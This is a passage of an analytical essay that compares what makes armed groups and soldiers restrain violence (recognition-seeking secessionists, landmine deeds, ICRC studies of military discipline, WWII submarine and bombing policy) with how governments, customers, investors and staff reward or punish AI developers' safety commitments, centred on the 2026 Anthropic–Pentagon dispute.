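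Foreign governments that claim to value restraint may also reward violence. *Fighting for Statehood*, Gazmararian's student thesis at Emory University, examines secessionist movements from 1970 to 2011. He argues that weak movements target civilians to draw in outside powers, which then help them defeat a state they could not have beaten alone. His data support a link between such violence and success, which conflicts with Fazal's account of what secessionists stand to gain. But this link does not show that foreign governments intervened because of the killing.

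In a related case, the Kosovo Liberation Army attacked Serbian police in 1998. Its political leader, Hashim Thaçi, later acknowledged that the group knew this would endanger Albanian civilians. Serbian reprisals helped bring NATO into the war in 1999, and in 2008 the United States and most of its allies recognised Kosovo as a state.

Stanton's later article, *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes* (2020), helps to reconcile this with her theory. She argues that rebels who spare civilians win Western diplomatic support mainly when they can contrast their conduct with the government's abuses. During Eritrea's war of independence, for example, the rebels won praise for treating captured Ethiopian soldiers decently while Ethiopia abused its rebel prisoners. If she is right, rebels get little credit for restraint when the government also behaves well, and a cynical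 group can gain by provoking the government into abuses.

Even a group that is rewarded for restraint seldom gets what it most wanted. Konaev and Fazal write that secessionists who sign a Deed in the hope of recognition "will almost certainly be disappointed". They may get help with clearing mines and caring for victims, or more support from local people, which could strengthen their position in talks about autonomy. Fazal warns that the world tells secessionists to behave well but does not reward those who do. Groups that notice this should lower their estimate of p.

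### After recognition is won or out of reach

Foreign governments rarely withdraw recognition from a state, so a group that has won recognition has less reason to impress them. Fazal notes that Croatian forces attacked Serb civilians, homes and churches during Croatia's war for independence, and that Croatian officials publicly condemned the attacks. The European Community recognised Croatia in January 1992. When the Croatian army retook the Krajina region in August 1995, most of the Serbs there fled, and soldiers killed hundreds of those who stayed and burned thousands of houses.

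South Sudan's independence movement hired diplomatic consultants and signed the landmine Deed before independence. In December 2013, two years after independence, government soldiers killed hundreds of civilians from the Nuer ethnic group in the capital, Juba. The movement had also committed serious abuses before independence, so no longer needing to win foreign recognition cannot fully explain the killings. South Sudan did join the landmine treaty in 2011.

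Other groups kept promoting the mine ban after they had gained power. The two main Kurdish parties in Iraq signed the Deed in 2002. After Saddam Hussein fell in 2003, some of their officials joined the national government and kept arguing for the ban, according to Geneva Call, and Iraq joined the treaty in 2007. Geneva Call's *Twenty years later, the Moro Islamic Liberation Front reaffirms its commitment* (2022) reports that the Front, which by then led an autonomous regional government in the Philippines, renewed its promise in 2022. Neither the Kurdish parties nor the Front still had much use for landmines, and mines left in the ground would have hurt the people they now governed.

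The Chechen separatists, who fought Russia for independence, are the opposite case. Fazal points out that international opinion turned sharply against them after the 2004 attack on a Russian school, in which more than 300 people died. In 2007 their leader, Doku Umarov, gave up the goal of a Chechen state and proclaimed an Islamic emirate across the North Caucasus. His followers bombed the Moscow metro in 2010 and an airport in 2011.

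In February 2012, Umarov ordered a halt to attacks on Russian civilians, saying that mass protests showed they no longer supported Vladimir Putin. He had given up on foreign recognition, but for a while he saw Russian civilians as a new audience and thought them worth sparing. He cancelled the order in 2013, before the Winter Olympics in Sochi. Umarov led the movement throughout, so the change is hard to attribute to the group's character.

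### Whether only restrained groups seek recognition

Perhaps the groups that seek recognition are those that were already restrained. The evidence on rebels is vulnerable to this same screening problem in several ways.

Some of the signs researchers use to identify legitimacy seeking may result from restraint. A group that massacres villagers will find it hard to build deep ties with them or run a council in their village. Jo's and Stanton's indicators could therefore correlate with good conduct even if seeking legitimacy had no effect on it.

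Reverse causation is less of a problem for Fazal's distinction between war aims, because a movement usually knows whether it wants a separate state before it has a record of treating civilians well or badly. But secessionists also have a reason other than legitimacy to spare the civilians nearest to them, who would be citizens of the new state. The Croatian case suggests that this reason matters, since the civilians Croatian forces attacked were Serbs whom they did not want as citizens. Fazal also concedes that much of the conduct she describes comes from military interest, and that it may not count as compliance when it only coincides with the law.

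Rules that bring a group no obvious military benefit are a better test of legitimacy seeking. Sparing its own villagers helps a group fight a guerrilla war, but letting the Red Cross inspect a prison mostly takes time and risks exposing a base. Jo and Thomson found that groups with a political wing and outside support were more likely to allow inspections, which is harder to explain by military self-interest. However, such groups may have treated prisoners better to begin with.

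Signing a Deed is weaker evidence that a group is willing to keep the rule. Strong groups sign more readily because they can do without mines, so some would probably have stopped using them anyway. GAM did not sign because it feared accusations it could not answer. Comparing signatories with other groups would therefore confuse a group's willingness to keep the rule with its strength and with the government's attitude to inspectors.

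Changes within a single group are the most persuasive evidence. Umarov's order and its reversal are one example, and the PKK, which went from bombing resorts in 1993 to signing the landmine Deed in 2006, may be another. These cases suggest that the wish for acceptance can restrain rebels, but only while they believe that people whose acceptance they want are watching. There are too few such cases to show how often this happens.

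## Who rewards or punishes AI developers

AI developers depend on outsiders more than most rebel groups do. They need customers, investors, skilled staff and the goodwill of governments, so they could lose a lot by breaking a safety promise. But these outsiders can enforce a promise only if they learn that it was broken, blame the developer, care about the breach, and can punish it. They must also want developers to show restraint, and in 2026 the US government punished a company for doing so.

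### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms of use had always barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human supervision. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with data about Americans when they wrote existing law.

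According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree, or the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he could use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, though this threat treated the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

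Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. In early March he issued formal designations under two laws. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that, as far as the company's lawyers know, the government had used one of these laws only once before, against a Swiss company with ties to Russia.

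OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million. Hegseth had warned Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards reported in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Anthropic lost the contract because of its refusal, but the military was not left short of AI.

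The ban also worried Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred businesses asked about the consequences of dealing with the company, and one partner moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic, as plaintiff, estimated that if all the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A judge suspended most of the measures within a month.

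Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth relied on | A military purchasing law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | 8 April: left the designation in force during the case |
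| Main ruling | 27 August: struck the designation down | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes, unlawfully | No |

The judges disagreed about what the government had punished. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco noted that the two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The department first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, his chief negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

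Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority in Washington thought it reasonable to designate a company that refused these uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a similar argument. It objects to letting a supplier keep control over lawful uses when the military depends on that supplier.

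The government punished Anthropic for making its limits public if Lin is right, or for the limits themselves if the majority is right. Outsiders can hold a company to its word only if its limits are public. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that the other suppliers they represent feared the same treatment.

The punishment had limits, because the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A developer can probably refuse more of the state's demands if its model is hard to replace.

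On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Customers

Many consumers sided with Anthropic. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On 28 February, the day after the ban, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often as the day before, and one-star reviews of the app rose by 775%. American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the day of the ban and another 51% the next day. On 2 March, Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time.

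These figures end on 3 March, so they show a spike but not a lasting loss. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday, but after the weekend's losses it had only 2% fewer than a week earlier. Its worldwide use grew by 3% on the Monday.

The boycott still mattered because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. If 2% of ChatGPT's users had left for good, they would have outnumbered Claude's entire mobile audience (0.02 × 60 = 1.2). The market leader can absorb the loss of enough users to transform a small rival, so consumers may be better able to reward a smaller company's restraint than to punish a larger company for lacking it.

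They also had an unusually easy decision, because the news named one company that had refused and one that had accepted, and switching apps took a minute. Some users were probably reacting to Trump rather than to AI safety. Users would have much less to react to if a company changed a capability threshold on page 20 of its safety framework.

The hundred or so business customers that contacted Anthropic were afraid of losing government work or a supplier, so they passed the government's punishment on to the company. There is no comparable sign of businesses leaving a developer because it weakened its safety framework.

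### A weakened promise that cost little

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same week that it refused the Pentagon. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that the company had dialled back its safety commitments, and according to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described the change the same way. Outsiders could therefore learn of the change and knew whom to blame.

A few of them cared a great deal. Mowshowitz argued that the change made future trust and coordination harder, both between Anthropic and others and between developers and governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind Anthropic even if it was later tempted to act otherwise. Both men thought Anthropic should answer for breaking its promise, though neither thought the promise alone was reason enough to keep the old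 policy.

These critics now expect less from Anthropic's next promise, which is a loss of reputation in the strict sense. Mowshowitz wrote that from then on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent". But he gave the company credit for admitting the change in advance and for standing up to the Pentagon.

It is hard to find evidence that the change hurt Anthropic financially. Claude was the most popular free app in the United States within days, though that surge could hide the loss of customers who left over the pause commitment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that by October the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Nobody knows how much it would have raised if it had kept the promise, but the change did not cut off its funding.

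A clearer breach also seems to have had few consequences. Z.ai sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 without having published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. The Seoul text set no penalty, and investors still bought the shares.

The Pentagon punished Anthropic because the company's two limits directly restricted what the Pentagon wanted to do. A pause commitment, by contrast, protects everyone a little, so few people have enough at stake to give up a product or an investment over it. The people who cared most about Anthropic's pause commitment were mainly researchers and writers, who could damage the company's reputation but had little business to withdraw.

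### Investors and stock market listings

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gives investors more information. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its October filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also listed the Pentagon dispute and Amodei's reputation as risks to the business. CBS News put the length of these warnings in its headline, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

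American securities law lets shareholders sue a company over materially false statements in such a filing. Shareholders would therefore have both a motive and a legal means to punish a developer that falsely told them it had strong safeguards. A developer that made the same claim to the public in a blog post would have less to fear. But because the law protects shareholders from being misled, a company can reduce its exposure by warning them that it may fail. A long list of risks makes a later failure easier to defend in court without making it less likely.

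Listing on a stock exchange may also give a developer shareholders who punish delay. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and making clear that it will not slow down alone. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless AI could take over the work of improving AI. Shareholders who believe that have reason to sell when the company announces a pause.

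Anthropic's founders have partly shielded themselves from this pressure. Mowshowitz finds that a special class of shares lets them run the company indefinitely, and that they and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit. Ordinary shareholders therefore could not easily stop the founders from pausing, or make them pause.

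Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been publicly traded for many years, yet the Future of Life Institute found that both Meta and Google DeepMind weakened their promises to pause. Being publicly traded was evidently not enough to hold them to those promises, although AI is only part of each company's business.

Some investors value restraint. Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and several others supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. Most of them invest partly for social purposes, so their support is weak evidence of how the large funds that buy most shares would react. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that other investors had contacted it with worries similar to its customers'.

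### Staff and the public

Employees are more likely than any outsider to notice a broken promise, and a company suffers when it loses its best researchers to a rival. In the clearest case of someone leaving over a promise, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He co-led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, but OpenAI kept growing.

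In 2026 staff exerted influence more through their reputations than by resigning. Besides the 1,386 who called for the means to slow AI down together, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case. OpenAI itself took the Pentagon's business. The employees' support did not lose their employers the contract, and it is easier to speak up about a rival's stand than about one's own employer's.

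The wider public favours restraint in general. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if these slowed development. This resembles the survey experiments on foreign wars, in which people disapproved of violations far more readily than they supported action against them. Most people have little occasion to act on their views about safety frameworks. They can delete an app, as some did in February 2026, or vote for candidates who promise regulation, but voting works slowly and voters also weigh many other issues.

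### Partners of the state and authors of the rules

Beyond a good reputation, some developers want to be trusted partners of the state and to help write the rules for the whole industry. Both roles depend on other people's acceptance, so the desire for legitimacy could restrain a developer as it restrains some rebel groups.

Anthropic has sought partnership with the government and supported state and federal laws on AI safety. It built special models for national-security agencies, briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and helped them, at no charge, use it to secure critical software. When the Pentagon required it to drop the two limits, Anthropic gave up the partnership, at least for a time. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's contract. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan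 House proposal that would require developers to admit outside evaluators.

A company that has already promised to admit evaluators gives up little by supporting a law that makes its rivals admit them too. Its support could be self-interested, but it is also a sensible response to the fear of being the only one to hold back. The support would be better evidence that the company wants restraint if the law required something it was not already doing.

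In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for AI. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. By September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Elon Musk suggested that the main American developers and three or four Chinese ones should test each other's models. Rivals would inspect closely because each gains if another's model fails, but for the same reason the company being tested might not trust their verdict.

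FINRA has power over brokers because nearly all of them must belong to it to do business with the public, and it can fine or expel them. A voluntary body for AI could only publish a bad result and rely on others to act on it. Its founders would also have a large say in which tests count, so the tests could favour safeguards they already have.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and asked developers to sign it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, while others must show this another way. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created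 legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

Whether a company signed the EU's code is a poor guide to how well it handles safety. Mistral signed the whole code, but a year later it got an F and came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and also got an F, while Meta signed nothing and came fourth. The pattern makes more sense if companies weighed the legal convenience of signing against their disputes with the EU, especially over copyright.

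Like rebels who give up weapons they hardly need, AI developers have mostly sought acceptance through steps that require little sacrifice, such as signing commitments, working with evaluators, testing models before release, and supporting laws. A long pause would be a much greater sacrifice, and no government has offered a status that would justify it. Whether restraint wins acceptance also depends on whose acceptance a developer seeks. Hegseth wanted a "more patriotic service" and meant one with fewer limits, so a developer that seeks the Pentagon's acceptance has reason to promise less restraint.

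### Rewards for documents and rewards for conduct

Outsiders mostly judge developers by what they publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute's grades also rely largely on published material. The institute's reviewers found that conduct on safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI fell short of what the companies said, and called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice. If so, a company can improve its reputation by publishing better statements without changing its practice. Mistral adds that the grades penalise developers whose customers can download a model and build in their own safeguards.

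Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, replies that the grades already affect discussions inside the companies. More than half answered the latest questionnaire, whereas almost none were interested at first. "It shows that they care," he told Axios. The responses do show that the companies care about the grade, but a company can answer a questionnaire without changing its conduct.

A better defence of documents is that critics can compare a company's conduct with them. People could say exactly what Anthropic had withdrawn in February 2026 because the company had written it down. DeepSeek has no safety framework, so it had nothing to withdraw and escaped that criticism, though the lack of a framework gets a poor grade in the index.

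Evaluators who work inside a company could see its conduct directly. But Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that they could not change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants common standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

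## Discipline inside armed forces

Customers, voters and foreign governments can press an organisation's leaders to keep a promise, but the people who keep or break it are often far below those leaders. In 1936 Germany accepted a treaty that forbade submarines to sink merchant ships before the passengers and crew were safe, and when war began in September 1939, its submarine captains had orders to follow those rules. On the first evening of Britain's war with Germany, Fritz-Julius Lemp, captain of the submarine U-30, torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. He seems to have mistaken it for an armed ship. The British concluded that Germany had begun unrestricted submarine warfare, but Lemp had gone beyond his orders.

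Soldiers can also show restraint when their commanders do not, as the infantry did along the quiet stretches of the trenches. In March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, but some men in the company refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers.

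A large army will commit many violations even if its soldiers rarely do. If each soldier in an army of 100,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of committing a serious violation in any month, the army will commit about 100 a month. A single company of 150 has a 14% chance of committing at least one in a month (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰) and an 83% chance over a year. An enemy who sees 100 violations a month may well think they are the army's policy.

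### What makes soldiers keep a rule

Commanders and comrades influence soldiers in several ways, and each of them can fail.

| Part of internal discipline | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and doctrine (official guidance on how to fight) | Soldiers know what their superiors want | The orders do not cover the case, or superiors hint that they do not mean them |
| Punishment | Soldiers fear the consequences of a violation | Nobody reports it, or the court is lenient |
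| Training | Soldiers have practised the right response | They practised it rested and unafraid |
| Peer norms | Soldiers do what their comrades expect | The comrades expect a violation, or cover it up |
| Identity | Soldiers see restraint as part of who they are | Leaders teach them to be proud of something else |

Punishment is the easiest of these to write into law, but it depends on someone reporting the crime. The army learned the scale of the killing at My Lai only after Ron Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about it from others, wrote to officials in Washington a year later. A court martial convicted one man, Lieutenant William Calley, of murdering 22 villagers. He served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

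Soldiers may obey a rule because they fear punishment, want to fit in, or think it is right. Terry and McQuinn use the term "socialisation" for the process by which a group brings its members to adopt its norms, and argue that restraint lasts longer when soldiers believe in the rule themselves. A soldier who obeys only out of fear has no reason to continue once he is alone with a prisoner.

### The commander's dilemma

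Training people to kill makes it harder for armies to restrain them. Hoover Green (2016) describes this problem in *The commander's dilemma*. To win, commanders need fighters who will use violence without hesitation, but they also need to control how much violence those fighters use, what kind, and against whom. Hoover Green first noticed the problem while interviewing officers and lawyers in El Salvador. In her view, groups that use violence indiscriminately usually lose, so even commanders who don't care about the law have a reason to want control.

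Hoover Green argues that rewards and punishments alone cannot solve the dilemma. Commanders see little of what happens on patrol, and a frightened soldier may act before weighing any penalty. Commanders therefore need fighters who want roughly what they want. She thinks the institution most likely to produce such fighters is political education, which is regular teaching about the social and political purposes of the war. In Drexel University's *The Commander's Dilemma* (2019), an interview about her book, she says the teaching must be detailed and that something as vague as "yay democracy" is not enough.

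Hoover Green's theory is mainly about the repertoire of violence, meaning the kinds of violence a group regularly uses and in what proportions. A group that kills 50 people and also rapes, loots and burns has a broader repertoire than one that shoots 100 suspected informers but does none of these things. She expects groups with strong and consistent political education to have narrower repertoires, and she found preliminary support for this when she compared reports of rape by rebel forces across countries.

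How groups recruit may explain some of the difference that Hoover Green attributes to education. The political scientist Dara Kay Cohen has shown that gang rape can create loyalty among fighters recruited by force. Groups that abduct their recruits probably also teach them little politics.

In El Salvador's civil war, the FMLN rebels gave their fighters political instruction, while the army filled its ranks partly by seizing young men from streets and buses. The United Nations commission attributed about 85% of the abuses reported to it to state agents, allied paramilitaries and death squads together. Complainants accused members of the armed forces in about 60% of cases. *Learning Restraint* (Hoover Green 2013) draws its evidence from this one war, which removes many differences between countries, but not those between a state army with aircraft and foreign aid and a guerrilla movement that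 needed villagers to feed it. Comparing units of the same force would help, and should be possible because *Armed Group Institutions and Combatant Socialization* (Hoover Green 2017) found that training and other institutions varied a good deal within each side as well as between them.

Research on Colombia comes closer to isolating the effect of teaching. In *Learning How Not to Fire a Gun*, Oppenheim and Weintraub (2011) used a survey of former insurgents and found that political training was associated with fewer killings of civilians, even after controlling for military training and punishment. But these former fighters were describing their own side and may remember its rules as stricter than they were.

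Teaching members what they are fighting for can also teach them whom to kill, so the content of the lessons matters at least as much as the amount. In *Ideology and civilian victimization in civil war*, Ahmadov and Hughes (2017) studied the conflict in Northern Ireland, where armed groups on both sides had clear political beliefs. They found that ideology was the most robust predictor of whether a group targeted civilians. Unionist groups, which wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, were consistently more likely to do so, while Republican groups, which wanted a united Ireland, were significantly more likely to attack combatants.

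### Orders first: the Red Cross study of 2004

The ICRC put orders and sanctions at the centre of its work with armies after its first large study of the subject, *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004). The study drew on a 1999 survey of about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. It added questionnaires from roughly a hundred fighters and former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo, a questionnaire for ICRC delegates, and a review of earlier research.

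People nearly everywhere agreed that war should have limits, but they disagreed on specific questions, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. Fighters who knew the rules were not much more inclined to follow them. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard gave three reasons for this gap between knowing the rules and following them. Being in a group dilutes each member's sense of responsibility, obedience shifts responsibility to a superior, and fighters find excuses for themselves. The researchers constantly encountered the excuse that the enemy had done the same.

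The ICRC study *The Roots of Behaviour in War* concluded that it is a mistake to see soldiers as morally independent. It therefore recommended that the ICRC spend less effort on persuading soldiers and more on getting rules into training, orders and penalties. It preferred law to moral appeals because a legal rule sets a clear limit, whereas people can stretch a value to fit what they want to do. Thomas Schelling similarly argued that "no gas" is a clearer limit than "some gas", though he was writing about limits between enemies rather than a soldier's reasoning with himself.

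Commanders can cause a massacre without ordering one. One finding is that violations sometimes follow an order, but seem to happen more often when no order forbids them or when soldiers get a hint that nobody will mind.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard's recommendations go further than their evidence. Their questionnaires recorded what about 400 fighters said, not what they did. Their argument about obedience relies on research outside war, such as Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger because an experimenter told them to. They also could not tell whether training, orders or penalties had the most effect on fighters' behaviour.

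### Law and values: the Red Cross study of 2018

The ICRC returned to that question with Terry and McQuinn's study of two state armies and six armed groups. For the armies, the political scientist Andrew Bell surveyed and interviewed 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. Soldiers in both armies said the threat of punishment under military and domestic law influenced them much more than the threat of punishment under international humanitarian law. But their comrades' expectations and "army values" influenced them more than either.

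One experiment compared the pull of law and of comrades directly. Soldiers had to advise their commander on whether to strike an insurgent bomb-maker who was staying in a residential area, although civilians would probably die. Bell's team varied what else they knew. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, describes the Australian results:

| What the soldiers learned | Average support for the strike |
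|---|---|
| Nothing more | Most in favour |
| The unit's legal officer thought it would violate humanitarian law | Weaker support |
| Most of the unit thought it unethical | Close to neutral |
| Both | Opposed, officers most clearly |

On average, soldiers opposed the strike only when they received both pieces of information. This is the main evidence for Terry and McQuinn's conclusion that law works best when soldiers also hear it as a statement of their own values, so that they see a violation as both illegal and "not who we are". Officers responded more than other ranks to both pieces of information.

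The experiment may understate the influence of law itself because the soldiers heard about the law from a military lawyer. Both Australian and Philippine soldiers rated training by military lawyers poorly because these officers rarely had combat experience, though Philippine junior soldiers thought highly of the ICRC's civilian lawyers. If a respected sergeant had told the soldiers in the experiment that the strike was illegal, support might have fallen further. The result is still uncomfortable, because telling soldiers that a strike would break the law did not, by itself, turn the average response against it.

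Another experiment varied whether a quarter, half or three quarters of a soldier's comrades opposed an operation that would kill many civilians. Opinion moved towards restraint as the share rose, but the effect weakened beyond half, so a trainer need not convince everybody. Peer opinion could presumably also work against restraint if half the unit favoured the operation, though Bell's surveys did not settle that.

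The study also gave reasons to doubt that classroom training alone is enough. During a week-long exercise at the Royal Military College in Australia, instructors kept cadets short of food and sleep and then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along. They were shocked when the instructors played back anonymised recordings, and said that this had taught them more than anything else. The college has since built such pressure into its ethics training. Terry and McQuinn also advise unit leaders to repeat the rules soon after a member dies or is injured, when revenge is most tempting. They recommend that leaders do this themselves, since a visiting psychologist does not have the same effect.

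Terry and McQuinn write in *Behind the scenes* that they chose four research projects from more than fifty proposals, partly because the projects were feasible and useful to the ICRC, so the cases are not a random sample of armed forces. Kaplan and Bell, who both took part in the study, add in *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* that it did not fully control for other features of the groups or their wars.

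Surveys also don't reliably show whether soldiers live by the values they profess. In 2020 an Australian military inquiry reported credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2016. None of the soldiers, including the perpetrators, claimed to have thought the killings were legal. Some carried spare weapons and radios to place beside bodies so that photographs would show an armed enemy. This practice probably began as a way to avoid questions when a man they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed, and it later helped soldiers hide murders. Terry and McQuinn report that bonds between comrades are strongest in special forces, who fight in small groups far from their headquarters. Soldiers with such strong bonds will often lie to protect each other.

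### The pull of protecting one's own troops

Soldiers who value civilian lives may still put their comrades first. Bell (2022), in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, describes a "combatant's trilemma" in which soldiers weigh protecting civilians against military advantage and the safety of their own force. For example, a patrol that comes under fire from a house with a family inside can call in an air strike, which protects the patrol and destroys the position but may kill the family. It can also clear the house on foot, which may save the family but endangers the patrol, or withdraw and give up the position.

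Bell surveyed and interviewed active-duty soldiers, as well as cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. Military training could change what they preferred to do on the battlefield. But shifting their priority from protecting their own force towards protecting civilians may take intensive training, and a yearly lecture on the Geneva Conventions is unlikely to be enough.

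Field evidence also suggests that the intensity of training matters. Terry and McQuinn report Bell's finding that in Iraq and Afghanistan, American units whose officers had received more intensive training in restraint were less violent towards civilians, even after he controlled for the officers' ability as combat leaders. But officers who seek out or qualify for that training may differ in other ways, which could explain part of the gap.

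In the winter of 2007–08, leaders in an American infantry brigade in Iraq held training sessions in which they discussed film clips about ethical problems with their soldiers. The psychiatrist Christopher Warner and colleagues gave anonymous surveys to 397 randomly chosen soldiers before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted to unnecessarily damaging private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%.

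These are large changes for a cheap programme, but there was no untrained brigade for comparison. Combat intensity predicted misconduct better than anything else, so a quieter period could have produced some of the improvement. Even after the training, about four in ten soldiers did not say they would report a comrade.

### What a military service thinks it is for

Training and peer norms affect how soldiers carry out a policy, but the culture of a whole military service can also affect which policies a government adopts. Legro defines this organisational culture as a service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight, which determine what it buys, practises and recommends to its government. *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) argues that armies disliked gas because it did not suit their way of fighting, and applies the same idea to submarines and the bombing of cities in the Second World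 War.

Clear rules were not enough to preserve restraint early in the Second World War. The 1936 treaty set out exactly what a submarine had to do, while no treaty covered bombing. Yet Germany loosened its submarine rules within weeks and had largely abandoned them by the end of 1939, whereas Britain and Germany avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities until well into 1940. Legro argues that many German naval officers saw the submarine as a weapon against trade, while the Royal Navy saw it as a way to support the battle fleet and hunt warships. The Royal Air Force had staked its identity as an independent service on bombing the enemy's homeland, but the German air force had trained mainly to support the army. Each side was quickest to drop restraint in the kind of warfare its own service favored.

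Culture affects how much leaders think they would gain by breaking a rule alone (T in the payoffs between two armies), and they can be badly wrong. Britain's air force believed in bombing well before it had evidence that it worked. Britain began bombing industry in the Ruhr in May 1940, and in August 1941 an official study of photographs found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

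Geography is an obvious rival explanation. Britain depended on imports, so attacking merchant ships made more sense for Germany than for Britain, whatever either navy believed. Germany also began the war with only 57 submarines and ambitious plans for large surface ships, which suggests that its navy was not devoted to submarine warfare. Legro's account fits the bombing case better, because Britain escalated despite good reason to fear German retaliation, though the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May had made the decision easier.

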